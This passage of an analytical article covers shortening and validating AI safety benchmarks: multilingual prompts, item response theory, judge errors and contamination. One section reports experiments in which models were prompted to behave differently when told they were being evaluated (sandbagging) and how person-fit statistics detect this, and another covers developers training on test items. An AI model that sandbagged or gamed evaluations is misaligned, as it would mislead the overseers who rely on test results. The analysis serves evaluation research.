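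Zhang and colleagues also simulated data with a single underlying ability and showed that noise can hide this structure. The main component explained 24 percent of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73 percent with ten. Running each prompt only once can therefore make safety look more fragmented than it is. The problem is probably worse outside English, since the models' replies were less consistent in languages with little training text, such as Javanese and Swahili.

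### A hundred prompts in ten languages

Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, for a total of 1,000 items. If switching to Swahili makes every model less safe by the same amount, the Swahili items don't change the ranking. They only average out some of the noise, and not the part that comes from the choice of prompts, because the prompts are the same in every language.

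For a numerical version, let the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 90 percent. A single result then has a variance of about 0.09. Let 0.06 of this come from the difficulty that a model has with a particular prompt in every language, and 0.03 from the particular translation and run. With all 1,000 items, the variance of the error in a model's score is

0.06/100 + 0.03/1,000 = 0.00063

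A test of 143 different English prompts would be just as accurate, since 0.09/143 is also 0.00063.

Now suppose that each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses in particular languages, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The evaluator wants to know which models are safest on average across the ten languages. The table shows how well four tests would correlate with the true scores in each case.

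| Test | Items | Language affects all models equally | Models differ by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts in English | 100 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 100 different prompts, ten in each language | 100 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 different prompts in English | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 prompts, each in all ten languages | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

When language affects all models equally, adding 900 translations raises the correlation from 0.86 to 0.89, while adding 900 new English prompts raises it to 0.98. When language affects some models more than others, English prompts alone cannot raise it above 0.81, however many are added. In that case, 100 prompts spread over the ten languages give a better ranking of the models than 1,000 prompts in English.

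A uniform shift in difficulty usually adds almost nothing, but translations can help to rank models that score near the maximum in English. If two models are 4 and 3 units above an item's difficulty in English (with a discrimination of 1), they pass it 98 and 95 percent of the time. In a language that makes the item 2 units harder for both, they pass it 88 and 73 percent of the time, and the item gives about five times as much information about the two models.

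### Differential item functioning

Translation can also change single items. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when models of equal overall ability have different chances of passing an item depending on a condition such as its language. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues extend the two-parameter IRT model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ + δ − β − γ − τ)))

Here α is the prompt's discrimination, β its difficulty in English and θ the model's ability in English. The other three terms are zero in English:

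- γ is how much harder a language makes all prompts for all models.
- δ is how much safer or less safe one model is in that language than its English ability and γ would predict.
- τ is how much harder one prompt is in that language than β and γ would predict. This is the DIF term.

If every model takes the same items, γ and τ apply to all models alike and can't by themselves put a less safe model ahead of a safer one. Errors in an English ranking come from δ. A benchmark could therefore show a lot of DIF and still rank the models correctly.

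DIF matters for choosing items because it changes which models an item can distinguish. In the data, the average discrimination is 2.7 and the median size of τ is 0.46. If a prompt has average discrimination and its difficulty in English exactly matches a model's ability, a translation that makes it 0.46 units harder leaves it with 69 percent of its information about that model. A translation that makes it one unit harder leaves 23 percent. A prompt that nearly all models refuse in English can become more informative when translation makes it harder.

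The responses alone don't fully separate these terms, because raising γ for Swahili by half a unit and lowering every Swahili τ by half a unit gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues fix the scale by choosing as anchors the 40 prompts whose behaviour changes least between languages and holding τ close to zero for them.

They tested this method on simulated data where they knew which prompts had shifted. When as many prompts had become easier as harder, nearly all the selected anchors were prompts that had not shifted. When half of the prompts had become harder and none easier, 60 percent of the selected anchors were shifted prompts, which is worse than choosing at random. Poor anchors would distort estimates of which languages and prompts are hard, but they would not change the order of the models within a language, because the error is the same for every model.

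### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested models on MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although models are usually expected to be less safe in languages with little training text. The 22 include all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's family of models, and all four of DeepSeek. With only one configuration per model, the count is 6 of 16, so the finding depends on a few models from three companies.

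Grok configurations that answer without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe replies to 35 percent of the prompts in English and 19 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali explains little of this gap. After Zhang and colleagues removed blocked requests and replies that showed the model had not understood the prompt, the rates for all Grok configurations combined were 22 percent in English and 13 percent in Bengali.

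A difference this large does not necessarily change the ranking. Every configuration from another company averaged no more than 12 percent over all ten languages, which is lower than even the 19 percent in Bengali. An English test would exaggerate how far behind the rest these Grok models are, but a Bengali test would probably still put them last.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on part of XSafety, a multilingual benchmark with different prompts and machine translations. Again 22 configurations, this time out of 53, were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations among them. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts or their translation.

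The spread of the estimates puts a limit on how badly English can misrank these models. Across configurations, θ has a standard deviation of 0.70, and δ has one of 0.38 in languages other than English. Nine of the ten languages contribute a δ to a model's average ability, so this average departs from English ability by an amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.34. However the departures are distributed among models and languages, English ability must then correlate with average ability at

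√(1 − (0.34/0.70)²) = 0.87

or more. If abilities follow bell curves, at most about one pair of models in six would change order. English prompts should therefore recover the broad order of these models, while neighbouring models could easily swap places.

A direct comparison in the same study shows more movement than this. Ranking the configurations by θ and by their failure rate over all ten languages gives a rank correlation of 0.81, and 43 percent of them move ten places or more. Language can't be the only cause, since it could hardly lower the correlation that much. Grok also moves in the wrong direction for that explanation. It is safer outside English, so including other languages should raise its rank, yet it ranks lower by failure rate than by θ. Some of the movement must come from the difference between counting unsafe replies and estimating ability.

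### Faulty translations and cultural differences

Measures of translation quality account for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, even though poor translation is the obvious explanation for DIF. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable faults in 11 percent. They rated 40 of the prompts poor or unintelligible.

Faulty translations matter more among the extreme cases. In Bengali, a request for help with hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one up. The Bengali item has a τ of 8.2, and only 43 percent of the replies counted as safe, though some of the others may have just answered the harmless question. The same prompt accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, each in a different language, so the English wording is probably part of the cause, since "hot-wire" suggests theft more clearly than a paraphrase does.

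Some prompts shifted even though the translation was perfect. Native speakers reviewed 30 such prompts with extreme τ values and thought that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible factor.

One mistranslated prompt hardly affects a score based on 315 prompts, but it makes up 4 percent of a score based on 25. A method that selects unusual prompts might also pick it because of the mistranslation.

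### Do informative items stay informative in translation?

Test items selected by Fisher information in English are useful in another language only if they also discriminate well there. Dhar and colleagues tested this on about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted separate IRT models for each language, using MGSM (250 mathematics problems in 11 languages) and 400 Global MMLU exam questions in seven languages.

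After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 48 percent of the tested items in MGSM and 32 percent in Global MMLU showed differential item functioning (DIF), meaning they were significantly easier or harder than in English. The rank correlation between pairs of languages was still about 0.5 for item difficulty, but only about 0.1 for discrimination.

An item that separates models sharply in English is therefore hardly more likely than other items to do so in Swahili. Noisy estimates could also produce a low correlation, but Dhar and colleagues report that estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed strongly within a language. The result counts against the idea that certain questions are informative about rankings because of their content.

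Dhar and colleagues then kept half of the items, chosen by how informative they were in one language, and used them to rank held-out models in the same language or another. The table gives the median rank correlations with the full benchmark. The figures for random halves are approximate.

| How the half was chosen | MGSM, same language | MGSM, other language | Global MMLU, same language | Global MMLU, other language |
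|---|---|---|---|---|
| By difficulty, with equal discrimination | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| By difficulty and discrimination | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.96 | – | 0.70 | – |

On MGSM, careful item selection was barely better than taking a random half in either setting. Nearly half of the items had shifted in difficulty, but the models kept their order, as the IRT model with a separate DIF term would predict. On Global MMLU, selecting items by difficulty carried over fairly well to other languages, and taking discrimination into account made it worse.

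The correlation of 1.00 is hard to believe. Dhar and colleagues split Global MMLU into six subjects, so each half has only about 33 questions. Such a half could reproduce the full ranking exactly only if the omitted questions had no effect on it, yet a random half reaches a correlation of only 0.70. The fall in accuracy from one language to another is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

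These are capability tests, and refusals may behave differently. The IRT model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to safety prompts can't show whether they do, because it assumes that each prompt's discrimination, or power to separate models, is the same in every language. A separate regression test in their study suggests that this assumption is wrong. Among prompts that were eligible as anchors but not chosen, discrimination differed from English in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages. But with so many responses, the test can detect even small differences, so the result doesn't show that different prompts are informative in other languages.

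### Errors by the judge

Language models decide whether most replies in these studies are safe. Let p be the true share of unsafe replies from a model, s the chance that the judge recognizes an unsafe reply, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. The measured share is then

f + (s − f)p

If the judge's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f are the same for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but keep the order. When models are nearly always safe, however, false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose model A gives unsafe replies 2 percent of the time and model B 3 percent, and the judge catches 90 percent of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 3 percent of A's safe replies, perhaps because A discusses the topic while declining, but only 1 percent of B's, the measured unsafe rates are 4.7 percent for A and 3.7 percent for B, so A ranks below B even though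 it is safer.

Errors of this size are realistic. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and two of them scored 300 replies to check it. One disagreed with the judge on about 7 percent of the replies and the other on about 3 percent. The measured failure rates of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations lie between 2.3 and 6.6 percent, so the disagreements are about as common as the failures.

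Changing the judge did not reorder models with widely separated failure rates. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the failure rate rose from 2.8 to 3.6 percent for a DeepSeek model, from 6.6 to 9.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 28.8 to 32.7 percent for a Grok model. But an increase of three points for one model and less than one for another is enough to reorder models with similar rates.

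The evidence is mixed on whether judges do worse outside English. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the human evaluators and the judge was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. Each figure is based on 30 replies, so one or two disagreements can change it greatly. Another comparison, on 9,450 replies, measured agreement among three language-model judges, which can agree and still make the same mistakes. Kappa was 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean, but only 0.66 in Javanese and 0.68 in Bengali.

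The items with the largest shifts are also harder to judge. For the 100 combinations of prompt and language that shifted most, the judges disagreed on 18 percent of the replies, compared with 10 percent for the rest. A method that favours unusual items could therefore pick up judge errors along with real differences between models.

Galisai and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each reply to their rewritten prompts was unsafe, with instructions to mark it unsafe when uncertain. A long literary interpretation is easier to mistake for an unsafe reply than a plain refusal is, so the judging may explain part of the rise from 4 to 55 percent. The three judges were also among the models tested, so any tendency to favour their own replies would directly affect the ranking.

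### Splitting the variance

To find out whether languages and attacks change the ranking, an evaluator can give every model the same requests in every language and under every attack, and split the variation in the results into parts. A result is then a sum of effects:

result = overall average + M + P + L + A + MP + ML + MA + PL + PA + LA + rest

M, P, L and A stand for the effects of the model, the prompt, the language and the attack. Each pair of letters stands for an interaction, the part of a result that the two separate effects don't explain. The rest includes more complicated interactions, variation between runs and judge errors.

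Only the terms that involve the model can change the ranking, because P, L, A, PL, PA and LA raise or lower all models' results equally. PL corresponds to DIF by language, and PA is the equivalent for attacks, where a disguise works better for some requests than for others.

To calculate an interaction, suppose model A is safe 90 percent of the time in English and 80 percent in Swahili, while model B is safe 84 percent of the time in English and 86 percent in Swahili. Both models average 85 percent, and the average across models is 87 percent in English and 83 percent in Swahili. Because the English average is 2 points above the overall average of 85 percent, A's expected score in English is 87 percent. It scores 90, so its interaction with English is +3 points. Its interaction with Swahili is −3, and B's interactions are −3 with English and +3 with Swahili. If B had scored 88 percent in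 English and 78 percent in Swahili instead, every interaction would be zero and A would rank above B in both languages.

For a test with n_P prompts, n_L languages and n_A attacks in all combinations, the variance of the error in a model's score is approximately

V(MP)/n_P + V(ML)/n_L + V(MA)/n_A + V(rest)/(n_P × n_L × n_A)

where V is the variance of each effect and the target is the model's score over all similar prompts, languages and attacks. More prompts reduce the first and last terms but not the other two. If the interaction between models and attacks has a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with five attack styles has an error of at least 4.5 points, even with a million prompts.

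The MultiJail results give a rough idea of how large the language effects are. Zhang and colleagues tested how well several methods predict held-out results. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a safe reply a higher prediction than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.50. Predicting from the language's failure rate alone scores 0.53, so L is very small. Their IRT model scores 0.89 without the DIF term and 0.94 with it, so PL is substantial. The variance of δ is about 30 percent of the variance of θ, so ML is smaller than the differences between models but too large to ignore.

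The size of MA is much less certain. In the averages from Galisai and colleagues, failure rates differ by 28 points between the weakest and strongest methods, so A is large. But A affects all models equally, and estimating MA would require each model's results under each method.

If ML and MA are small compared with M, direct requests in English rank the models nearly the same way as the whole suite, and most translations and attacks are redundant. If they are large, the ranking depends on which languages and attacks the suite includes and how it weights them. A few attack styles could then decide the order of the models, even though each style covers hundreds of equally informative prompts. A search for influential single items would not detect this.

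## What does a short safety test miss?

Most studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces a ranking. Safety evaluators often have other aims, such as finding the harmful requests that a model complies with, so that its developer can fix those failures, or showing that its failure rate is below some limit. A ranking doesn't identify those requests or show how often a model fails. A short test can perfectly rank ten models with failure rates from 20 to 29 percent, but the ranking would be the same if the rates ran from 0.20 to 0.29 percent.

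*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark on a Meta analytics agent, which answers questions about data, while its developers kept changing it. One time-saving method skipped questions whose results had been stable over the past week and filled in the usual result. The version that skipped the most ran only 20 percent of the questions. It ranked the runs about as well as 100 random questions did (a correlation of 0.90 versus 0.91), but its average error in the pass rate was 7.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the random questions. It also could not detect a new failure on any question it skipped.

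### Items that every model passes

Methods for shortening safety benchmarks discard such items on purpose. Before choosing a fixed subset, Spagliardi and colleagues drop every item whose variance across models, p(1 − p), is 0.01 or less, where p is the share of models that respond safely. With 82 models, a single failure gives a variance of 0.012, so with that many models or fewer, the rule removes exactly the items on which all models agree.

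Leaving out items that every model passes makes sense for a ranking, but some of these items may test the most basic safeguards. If every model so far has refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, a test without that item would miss a later model that does explain it, even though this would be far more alarming than failing a borderline request.

Fitting an IRT model doesn't reveal this either. When no model fails an item, any sufficiently low difficulty fits the data, so the difficulty estimate keeps falling unless a prior limits it. The IRT model then predicts that a new model will almost certainly pass the item, only because no earlier model failed it.

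### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a model responds unsafely to a share p of some large supply of requests. The chance that it passes n randomly drawn requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n. The table also gives the chance that a test finds at least one failure when the true failure rate is 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

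| Random items | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of finding a failure at a 1% rate | Chance of finding a failure at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| 25 | 11% | 22% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Ten items can be enough to recover most of a safety ranking, but they can't show that a model is safe. A model that complies with one harmful request in five would still pass all ten randomly chosen items 11 percent of the time.

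The bound also assumes that the judge detects every unsafe reply. If it detects only 90 percent of them, the bound for 1,000 items rises from 0.30 to 0.33 percent. The bound applies only to requests like those in the supply, and real users and attackers may send different ones. The full benchmark has the same limit.

### Why selected items don't give this bound

The calculation requires a random sample. If an evaluator picks the most discriminating items, the others have no chance of being chosen, so the results can't be used to put an upper limit on how often the model might fail on the rest.

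Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items includes 30 about one kind of poison, and every earlier model passes all 30. A new model fails these 30 and passes everything else, so its failure rate is 3 percent. A test made of the 100 items that best distinguish the earlier models would include none of the 30, so the new model would get a perfect score. A random sample of 100 items would include at least one of the 30 about 96 percent of the time.

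A model's failure rate on the selected items is not an estimate of its failure rate on the whole benchmark. An adaptive test is designed to select items that the model has an even chance of passing. If the benchmark has enough hard items, a model that fails 2 percent of the whole benchmark could fail nearly half of its adaptive test. She and Lin therefore use an IRT model to convert adaptive test results into an estimated pass rate.

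That conversion can make a few answers look more conclusive than they are. Suppose a model passes six items, all with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0. Under Spagliardi and colleagues' prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its estimated ability is 1.13. The predicted chance that it fails an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of −2 is then 0.2 percent. Six passes on random items would give an upper bound of 39 percent on its failure rate. The lower figure comes from the earlier models, because those that passed the harder items nearly always passed the easier ones. The prediction assumes that the new model follows the same pattern, which is what an evaluator searching for failures needs to find out.

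### Risks that the test never touches

Six adaptive items were enough to rank models on AIR-Bench 2024, but they can cover at most six of its 314 risk categories, or 2 percent. If the categories are equal in size, 38 random prompts would cover about 36 of them on average.

Covering every category once takes 314 prompts, less than 6 percent of the benchmark. This would reveal a model that always fails in some category, but a model that fails half the requests in a category would pass that category's one prompt half the time. Even the full benchmark has only about 18 prompts per category. If a model passes all 18, and they resemble a random sample of such requests, the upper bound on its failure rate in that category is 15 percent.

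An evaluator can't assume that two models with the same ability fail on the same requests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item test could distinguish all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of their eight benchmarks. Yet the models in those 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs.

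Changes in one model can be just as uneven. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested two small open models on three dimensions of alignment and found drift concentrated in particular dimensions, which a single overall score would have missed. When the test finds no drift, it gives the largest drift that could still be hidden, much like the upper bound on failures.

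### How quickly item properties go out of date

An item's difficulty and discrimination describe how the calibration cohort responded to it, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as intrinsic properties of the item. The adaptive method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* still holds both values fixed when it scores a new model, as any method must to avoid recalibrating.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models but omits some recent ones. It includes only the mini and nano versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. Its newest Anthropic models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it lacks Claude Opus 4.8, which HEARSAYBENCH tested. Its newest Qwen models from Alibaba are version 3.6, but a test of Qwen3.8-27B has since appeared. Spagliardi and colleagues give the number of models for each benchmark but don't list them, so readers can't check for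 similar gaps.

Both studies also split their models at random into calibration and test groups, so their results show that a short test works for other models of the same period, but not that it works for later ones. On capability benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that most prediction methods got much worse on models stronger than those used for calibration. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their calibrated items, which may include too few near the level of a future model. They address this by generating new items on demand.

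In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long a set of selected questions stayed difficult. A language model drafted multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and 2,665 passed a series of quality checks. The researchers kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open-weight models got wrong. The seven models scored between 47 and 75 percent on these. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored higher than all seven, and the best had reached 91.6 percent.

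Time is probably not the only reason. The seven models were all open-weight and included Llama-3.3-70B, so stronger commercial models presumably existed when the selection was made. The ranking can still work for models that score above the range, because the best model got about 142 questions wrong, which leaves room to separate it from others. But all seven models had answered the 969 discarded questions correctly, and the selected set can't show whether a later model gets any of them wrong.

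*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives more general evidence of ageing. Across 19 open-source models and 12 benchmarks, recent evaluations predicted near-future performance better than older ones, which more often led to very large errors. But its argument is mainly about how text changes over time, not item properties estimated from older models.

The results from Meta are more encouraging. She and Lin chose questions using the first 28 days of data and tested them on the next 24 days. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points. On 299 runs of five other families of agents, without recalibration, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions. A single day of calibration data worked about as well as four weeks. But they selected questions evenly across the range of difficulty, not for high discrimination. They also note that the agent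 may have changed little during the study, and they recommend recalibrating after any material change to it.

### Training on the test

A developer can improve a model's score on a short test with much less training than on a long one. Suppose a model fails 320 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, including 8 of the 25 in the short version. If the developer trains the model to pass those 8 items and nothing else changes, its failure rate falls from 32 percent to zero on the short test, but only to 31.2 percent on the full benchmark.

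Fonseca Rivera and colleagues release their short tests and the fitted item properties, so a developer would know which 75 items to train on. Keeping the list of items secret wouldn't fully protect an adaptive test, because anyone with the item properties can work out which items it is likely to use.

There is good evidence that training on test questions inflates scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of the mathematics benchmark MATH into the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With just one copy, a model reached a lower error than the paper's extrapolation says is possible without the leak, even with unlimited computing power. *DyePack* (2025) also found inflated scores after a single pass through the test data. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier studies found that small amounts of leaked test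 material can have this effect, even when reworded.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that further training could make a model forget leaked questions, though a statistically significant effect remained for those it had seen 144 times. A developer who wanted to cheat could avoid this forgetting by training on the test last.

None of these experiments compares how easily developers can game short and long versions of the same test, so that part of the argument rests on the arithmetic. The closest evidence comes from *DyePack*, which catches cheating by planting hidden patterns that a model learns if it trains on the test. As the dataset grew, the patterns worked better and false accusations became rarer, so a leak is harder to prove when the test is short.

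Keeping questions private or replacing them regularly reduces the risk, but evaluators have to calibrate each new question on enough models before they can use its item properties.

### Detecting altered behaviour from response patterns

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Fitted item properties can help detect this because they show which combinations of results are unlikely. Suppose an IRT model estimates that an AI model has a 95 percent chance of passing an easy item and a 20 percent chance of passing a hard one. Passing only the easy item gives the same score as passing only the hard one, but the first result has a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the second 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

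Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to a whole test. For results x of 1 or 0 and predicted chances P, the logarithm of the probability of the pattern is

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

The statistic l_z is the log-likelihood of a model's pattern of answers, minus the value expected at the model's estimated ability, divided by the standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability.

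Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 HarmBench items. In a system prompt, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models applied this caution to every item (uniform), only to their weakest category of harm (targeted), or only to prompts with a trigger phrase (triggered). The instruction was plain, gave the model a persona, or offered an incentive. They set the detection threshold at the value that flagged 10 percent of 171 unaltered models.

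| Altered behaviour | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective changes are easier to detect because they make a model unusually strict on only some items, whereas a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary, stricter model. The counts are small, so detecting 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44 to 97 percent.

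False alarms would also be common. If 5 of 100 models sandbagged selectively, and the statistic flagged 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the honest models, it would flag four or five sandbagging models and nine or ten honest ones, so only about a third of the flags would be correct.

Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate helps detect uniform caution, which raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units. With a 40-item test, this comparison flagged 84 percent of uniformly cautious runs. Using both methods together flagged 94 to 97 percent of runs of every kind, but only with a false-positive rate of at least 10 percent. The earlier estimate must also come from a time when the model was behaving normally.

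Very short tests may not work for this purpose. With 100 items instead of 196, the person-fit statistic still flagged all 11 targeted runs with the plain instruction, but only one of 11 uniform runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report results for 10 or 25 items. Judging from the formula, adaptive tests may have a further problem, because they select items with P close to 0.5. When P is exactly 0.5 for every item, all patterns of passes and fails are equally likely, so none can look suspicious. Detection depends on easy items that the model should pass and hard ones that it should fail, and a ranking test leaves out many of these.

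All of these models changed their behaviour because they were prompted to. None had been trained to do so or to avoid detection, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say a trained model might be harder to catch. The results therefore don't show that the method would detect a model that hides its behaviour without being told to.

### What short tests are good for

A short test is most useful when the alternative is to test rarely or not at all. At Meta, one run of the benchmark takes about three hours, and developing and monitoring the agent takes tens of thousands of runs. The company deployed fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions, according to She and Lin. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short safety tests to compare training methods, check versions of a model during training, and look for changes caused by fine-tuning or a new system prompt.

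Instead of running all of AIR-Bench once, a developer could use the same amount of testing to check 56 versions of a model on 100 random items each. Suppose the normal failure rate is 2 percent and the developer investigates whenever a version fails at least six items. A normal version would trigger an investigation less than 2 percent of the time. If a training mistake raised the failure rate to 10 percent, the next check would catch it 94 percent of the time. If the rate rose only to 3 percent, each check would have an 8 percent chance of catching it.

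Release decisions need more precision. She and Lin note that rank correlations and average errors don't directly measure how often a short test misses a regression. Their figures allow a rough estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 200-question test would approve an agent that is truly 2 points below the required pass rate about 13 percent of the time, and a 100-question test would approve it about 27 percent of the time. She and Lin advise developers to run the full benchmark periodically and compare its result with the short test's estimate.

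A shorter test also leaves room for wider coverage, as Spagliardi and colleagues point out. Using one prompt for each AIR-Bench category would leave about 5,400 responses for other benchmarks, languages or attacks. An evaluator could also repeat a test with a model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, so a model could pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off.

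## How can an evaluator check whether a suite depends on a few items?

An evaluator who already has item-level results for a hundred or more models can test directly whether a suite depends on a few items. Neither of the two safety studies did this. The test needs little computing power, since fitting and selecting items for six benchmarks took Spagliardi and colleagues one to two hours on ordinary processors.

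### Preparing the response matrix

The evaluator needs every model's result on every item, along with the prompt, the scoring method, the judge and the date of the run. The date matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one online model after two months, its results had changed on 34 percent of the TruthfulQA items, when they expected 2 percent from ordinary variation. They also found two catalogue entries whose results differed less from each other than each entry's results differed between two runs, so both names probably led to the same model. If one copy of a model is in the calibration cohort and the other is among the held-out models, the held-out test becomes too easy.

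The next check, which needs no statistical model, is to count the zero-variance items, meaning those on which every model gets the same score. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, 22 of 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro had no variance across 72 models. The count depends on how many models there are. If each model has a 1 percent chance of failing an item, ten models will all pass it 90 percent of the time, but a hundred models will all pass it only 37 percent of the time. It therefore helps to count twice, once for the whole cohort and once for the strongest ten or so models. If 90 percent of the items have no variance among those ten, the other 10 percent determine their order.

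For each pair of models next to each other in the ranking, the evaluator can also use the matrix to count how many items would have to be deleted to swap them and to check whether the lead is larger than chance would explain, as in the earlier calculation with x and y.

### Why small cohorts mislead

To find the most informative items, the evaluator fits an IRT model, or one for each ability if the suite measures several. However, some items will rank highest in estimated discrimination partly because random error inflated their estimates.

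In the split-half check described earlier, the 25 items that discriminated most in one half of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' models kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38 percent on HarmBench. These figures come from fits without a prior.

Estimation error alone could produce figures like these. Suppose 500 items all have the same true discrimination, and the logarithm of each estimate from half of the models has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 25 highest estimates will average about three times the overall average. When the same 25 items are estimated on the other half of the models, their average will be close to the overall average, or about 34 percent of what it was in the first half. With four times as many models, the errors would be half as large, and the 25 highest estimates would average about 1.8 times the overall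 average.

Regularization limits these errors by making extreme values costly, including the runaway estimates for items that happen to divide the models perfectly. With a log-normal prior on discrimination, the fit in effect subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each item:

penalty = (ln a − μ)² / (2s²)

Spagliardi and colleagues used μ = 0 and s = 1. The penalty is then 0.24 for a discrimination of 2 and 10.6 for a discrimination of 100, and the latter far exceeds the improvement in fit that a steeper curve could normally bring. The prior is still loose, with 95 percent of its probability between 0.14 and 7.1. Using priors of this kind on both discrimination and the item's intercept, which sets how easy the item is, raised the split-half figures to 68 and 76 percent.

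The evaluator should also compare the top items' discrimination in the second half with the average item's, because a high percentage can be misleading. A very strong prior would pull all the estimates to nearly the same value, so the top 25 would keep almost 100 percent of their discrimination while being no better than the rest. Suppose the average item has a discrimination of 1.0. If the top 25 average 3.0 in the first half and 2.3 in the second, they do discriminate better than average, but if they go from 1.2 to 1.0, they have kept 83 percent and have no advantage.

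Simpler measures of discrimination can look more stable than they are. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used the correlation between an item and the rest of the test. It drew 72 models from a pool of 122, repeated this a thousand times, and found that the new values correlated at 0.97 on average with those from the original 72 models. But the samples overlapped with the original models, which were part of the pool, and a high correlation over 1,000 items is little evidence that the top 25 stay the same. The 90 percent interval for a single item was still 0.23 wide on average.

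### Plotting the share of information

With the fitted values, the evaluator can sort the items from most to least informative and plot the cumulative share of information against the share of items. A straight diagonal line means all items contribute equally. To keep chance errors from distorting the curve, the evaluator should order the items using half of the models and calculate the information values using the other half.

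The curve also needs to cover more than one level of ability. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated each item's information for the median model and found that a few items dominated the total on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP. Different items may dominate for the strongest models. They also used the same models to estimate the items' parameters and to measure the information, so the results probably overstate how much a few items dominate.

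Even an accurate curve can't show whether the remaining items would rank the models badly. That takes tests on held-out models.

### Chosen items against random ones

The first of these tests compares a chosen subset with many random subsets of the same size, using models that were not used to choose it. If the suite has several benchmarks, the random subsets should take as many items from each benchmark as the chosen one does. Otherwise, the chosen subset could beat the random ones just because it has more items from the benchmarks that most influence the combined ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues matched their random subsets in this way.

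Ramprasath's project chose items and tested them on the same models. On MMLU, the 28 most informative items gave a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for 28 random items. By the earlier rule for converting correlations into test lengths, each chosen item was worth about 7.6 random ones. In the safety studies, the largest such advantage on held-out models was 4.2, on AIR-Bench. The comparison is only a rough one because the benchmarks differ, but some of the 7.6-fold advantage must come from using the same models for both steps.

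If random subsets do about as well as the chosen one, the suite is redundant. If the chosen subset does much better than random on the old models but no better on new ones, the selection was fitting noise. A clear advantage on new models means some items are more efficient than others, but it doesn't show whether the ranking depends on them.

### Deleting the most informative items

The deletion test checks whether a suite depends on a few items. The evaluator uses the calibration models to estimate which items are most informative, removes those items, and ranks the held-out models on the remaining items. For comparison, the evaluator also removes the same number of items at random, many times.

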